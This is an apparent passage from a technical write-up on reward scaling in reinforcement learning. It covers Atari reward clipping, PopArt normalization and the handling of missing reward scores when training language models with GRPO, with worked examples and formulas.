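In multi-task learning, the scale problem became prominent with Atari games. Their highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN agent, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games, but the paper noted that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

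Clipping also changes the agent's objective. If all rewards are at least 1, the agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as a pellet. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, since the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

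Clipping rewards changes the agent's goal, but it does not always lower the final score. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) compared agents trained with clipped and unclipped rewards in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to rush to the valuable mothership and advance to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. A developer who clips reward-model scores when training a language model changes the goal in a similar way.

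### PopArt

To train without clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues developed PopArt, which stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The method standardizes the returns that the value function learns to predict, where a return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The mean and standard deviation have to change during training because a better agent earns larger returns. PopArt therefore keeps running estimates. For each new return $G$, with a small step size $\beta$,

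$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta G, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}.$$

The network predicts a normalized value $n(s) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}(s) + b$, where $\mathbf{h}(s)$ is the output of its last hidden layer. The actual value estimate is $v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$. If only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changed, all of the network's estimates would change with them, including correct ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer whenever the statistics move to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$:

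$$\mathbf{w}' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

For example, with $\mu = 50$ and $\sigma = 10$, a normalized value of 0.4 means a value of 54. If the statistics change to 60 and 20, the adjusted layer outputs −0.3, which still means 54.

The 2016 experiments trained a separate agent for each of 57 games. Agents with PopArt did at least as well as agents with clipped rewards on 32 of them. The median difference was close to zero, so PopArt made clipping unnecessary but didn't raise typical performance.

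The gains were much larger when one agent had to learn all the games together. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, gave each task $i$ its own statistics and its own output of the value network, while all tasks shared one policy. The policy update becomes

$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

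Each task's advantage is thus divided by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of that task's returns, which is a form of source-level scaling. Like the divisor in QwenLong-L1.5, $\sigma_i$ includes differences between easy and hard starting points as well as differences between attempts. Because it is a running estimate, it is less noisy than a divisor computed from a single batch.

The scores in the table are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The Atari figures are medians over the games, and the DeepMind Lab figures are means with each task capped at 100%.

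| Benchmark | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With the original rewards and no normalization, the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt helped even with clipped rewards, because games also differ in how often they give a reward. A control agent with separate value outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the extra outputs don't explain the gain.

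These effects are much larger than the gain of one or two points from source-level division in the long-document studies. Atari returns differ by orders of magnitude, while the scores in those studies all lay between 0 and 1. PopArt did not remain the preferred method for single games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compressing large values with a nonlinear function worked significantly better than PopArt on unclipped Atari and had become the dominant approach.

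A run that used PopArt with missing scores would have to keep the placeholders for those scores out of the statistics. If a model answers 90% of a source's prompts correctly, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.30. If half of the scores then go missing at random and the code records them as zeros, the standard deviation rises to 0.50, although the model hasn't changed.

### An objective that doesn't matter and a value that is unknown

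A missing correctness score can mean two things. For a birthday speech, correctness doesn't matter, so its weight is 0. For a math problem from a web forum, correctness has the usual weight of 1 but an unknown value.

The table shows a response with a style score of 0.8 in each case, with the usual style weight of 0.5.

| Prompt | Weight of correctness | Correctness | True total | Total with zero filling |
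|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday speech | 0 | Does not apply | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forum problem | 1 | 0 or 1, unknown | 0.4 or 1.4 | 0.4 |

A weighted sum with zero filling gives both responses the same reward, so the training code can't treat them differently. Ranking responses by style is exactly right for the speech but mostly a guess for the forum problem. If half of the forum answers are right, correctness is unrelated to style, and the style scores are those of the running example, the correlation between the style-only reward and the true total is only 0.22. GRPO nevertheless gives both groups full-sized advantages.

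Under Pareto comparison, the code would drop correctness for the speech and compare the responses on style. For the forum problem, one response would count as better than another only if it dominated for every possible value of the missing scores. If correctness is unknown for all the responses, any of them might be the only right answer, so none is certain to dominate another and the group would give no training signal.

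With some scores available, a partial ranking is possible. In the next group, the run has lost the correctness score of response 2.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Total with zero filling | Possible totals | Certain to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Unknown | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 or 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

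Zero filling ranks response 3 above response 2, but the scores don't support this. They do support the rankings of the other five pairs. A training method based on pairs of responses could use those five and skip the sixth. GRPO needs one number per response, so it can't leave just one pair undecided.

### Worst-case bounds

Another approach is to maximize the reward under the worst values the missing scores could have. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relates this idea to scalarization, since each possible version of an uncertain problem can serve as one objective. Maximizing a weighted sum of these objectives optimizes the average over the versions. Maximizing their minimum gives a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent optimizes for the worst version.

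If each missing score could independently take any value between 0 and 1, planning for the worst case means replacing each one with zero, as with monitored Markov decision processes. This holds only when zero is the lowest possible score. For a safety penalty between −1 and 0, filling in zero assumes the best case.

Worst-case planning differs from zero filling when the missing scores depend on each other. Suppose the answer to a forum problem is either 12 or 15, with a 70% probability that it is 12. If the model answers 12 with probability $p$ and 15 otherwise, its success rate is $p$ if the correct answer is 12 and $1-p$ if it is 15.

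| Rule | What training maximizes | Best $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in zeros | 0 | Any |
| Average over the cases | $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$ | 1 |
| Worst case | $\min(p,\, 1-p)$ | 0.5 |

Optimizing the average is better if the 70% is reliable. Optimizing the worst case keeps both answers in use, which guards against a confident mistake but lowers expected accuracy. ResZero, the fallback in JURY-RL, also works against an early consensus, although it doesn't optimize a worst case.

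Training code can distinguish the two kinds of gap by recording why each score is missing. TRL's `None` doesn't record the reason. If a component doesn't apply, the code can drop it and train on the others at full strength. If the score is unknown, the developer can estimate it, obtain it later or give the group less influence. TRL's `normalize_then_sum` setting reduces the influence of both the speech and the forum problem, which is reasonable for the forum problem but may be unwanted for the speech.

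### Where the parallel with language models fails

Robots and Atari agents collect rewards over many steps. Roijers and colleagues explain that a nonlinear scalarization of a long episode may no longer equal a sum of rewards per step, so standard algorithms don't apply. This problem doesn't arise for most responses in a language-model run, which get a single reward at the end, so the code can apply any nonlinear function to the scores and train on the result. It returns for agents that receive rewards during a long task.

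GRPO also compares responses within a group, which neither MO-MPO nor PopArt does. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels immediately, whereas PopArt has to learn it. But dividing by the group's standard deviation means that GRPO no longer maximizes a fixed weighted sum over prompts. For right-or-wrong scores, with $p_x$ the probability of a correct answer to prompt $x$, the expected gradient in large groups is

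$$\sum_x \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_x}{\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)}} = \nabla_\theta \sum_x 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}.$$

GRPO thus maximizes a nonlinear function of the success rates. GDPO also changes the balance between components from prompt to prompt. The result that weighted sums reach the Pareto front therefore doesn't apply directly to either method. It does apply to a run that only subtracts the group mean, like the one in Olmo 3.

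The third difference is that GRPO has no value function. The part of PopArt that preserves the network's outputs therefore has nothing to act on, and only the division by $\sigma_i$ remains. A GRPO version of MO-MPO could replace $Q_k$ with the observed scores of the sampled responses, but it would have no prediction for a response without a score. PPO runs such as T1 are closer to the older setting, because they learn a value function that could have a separate output for each source.
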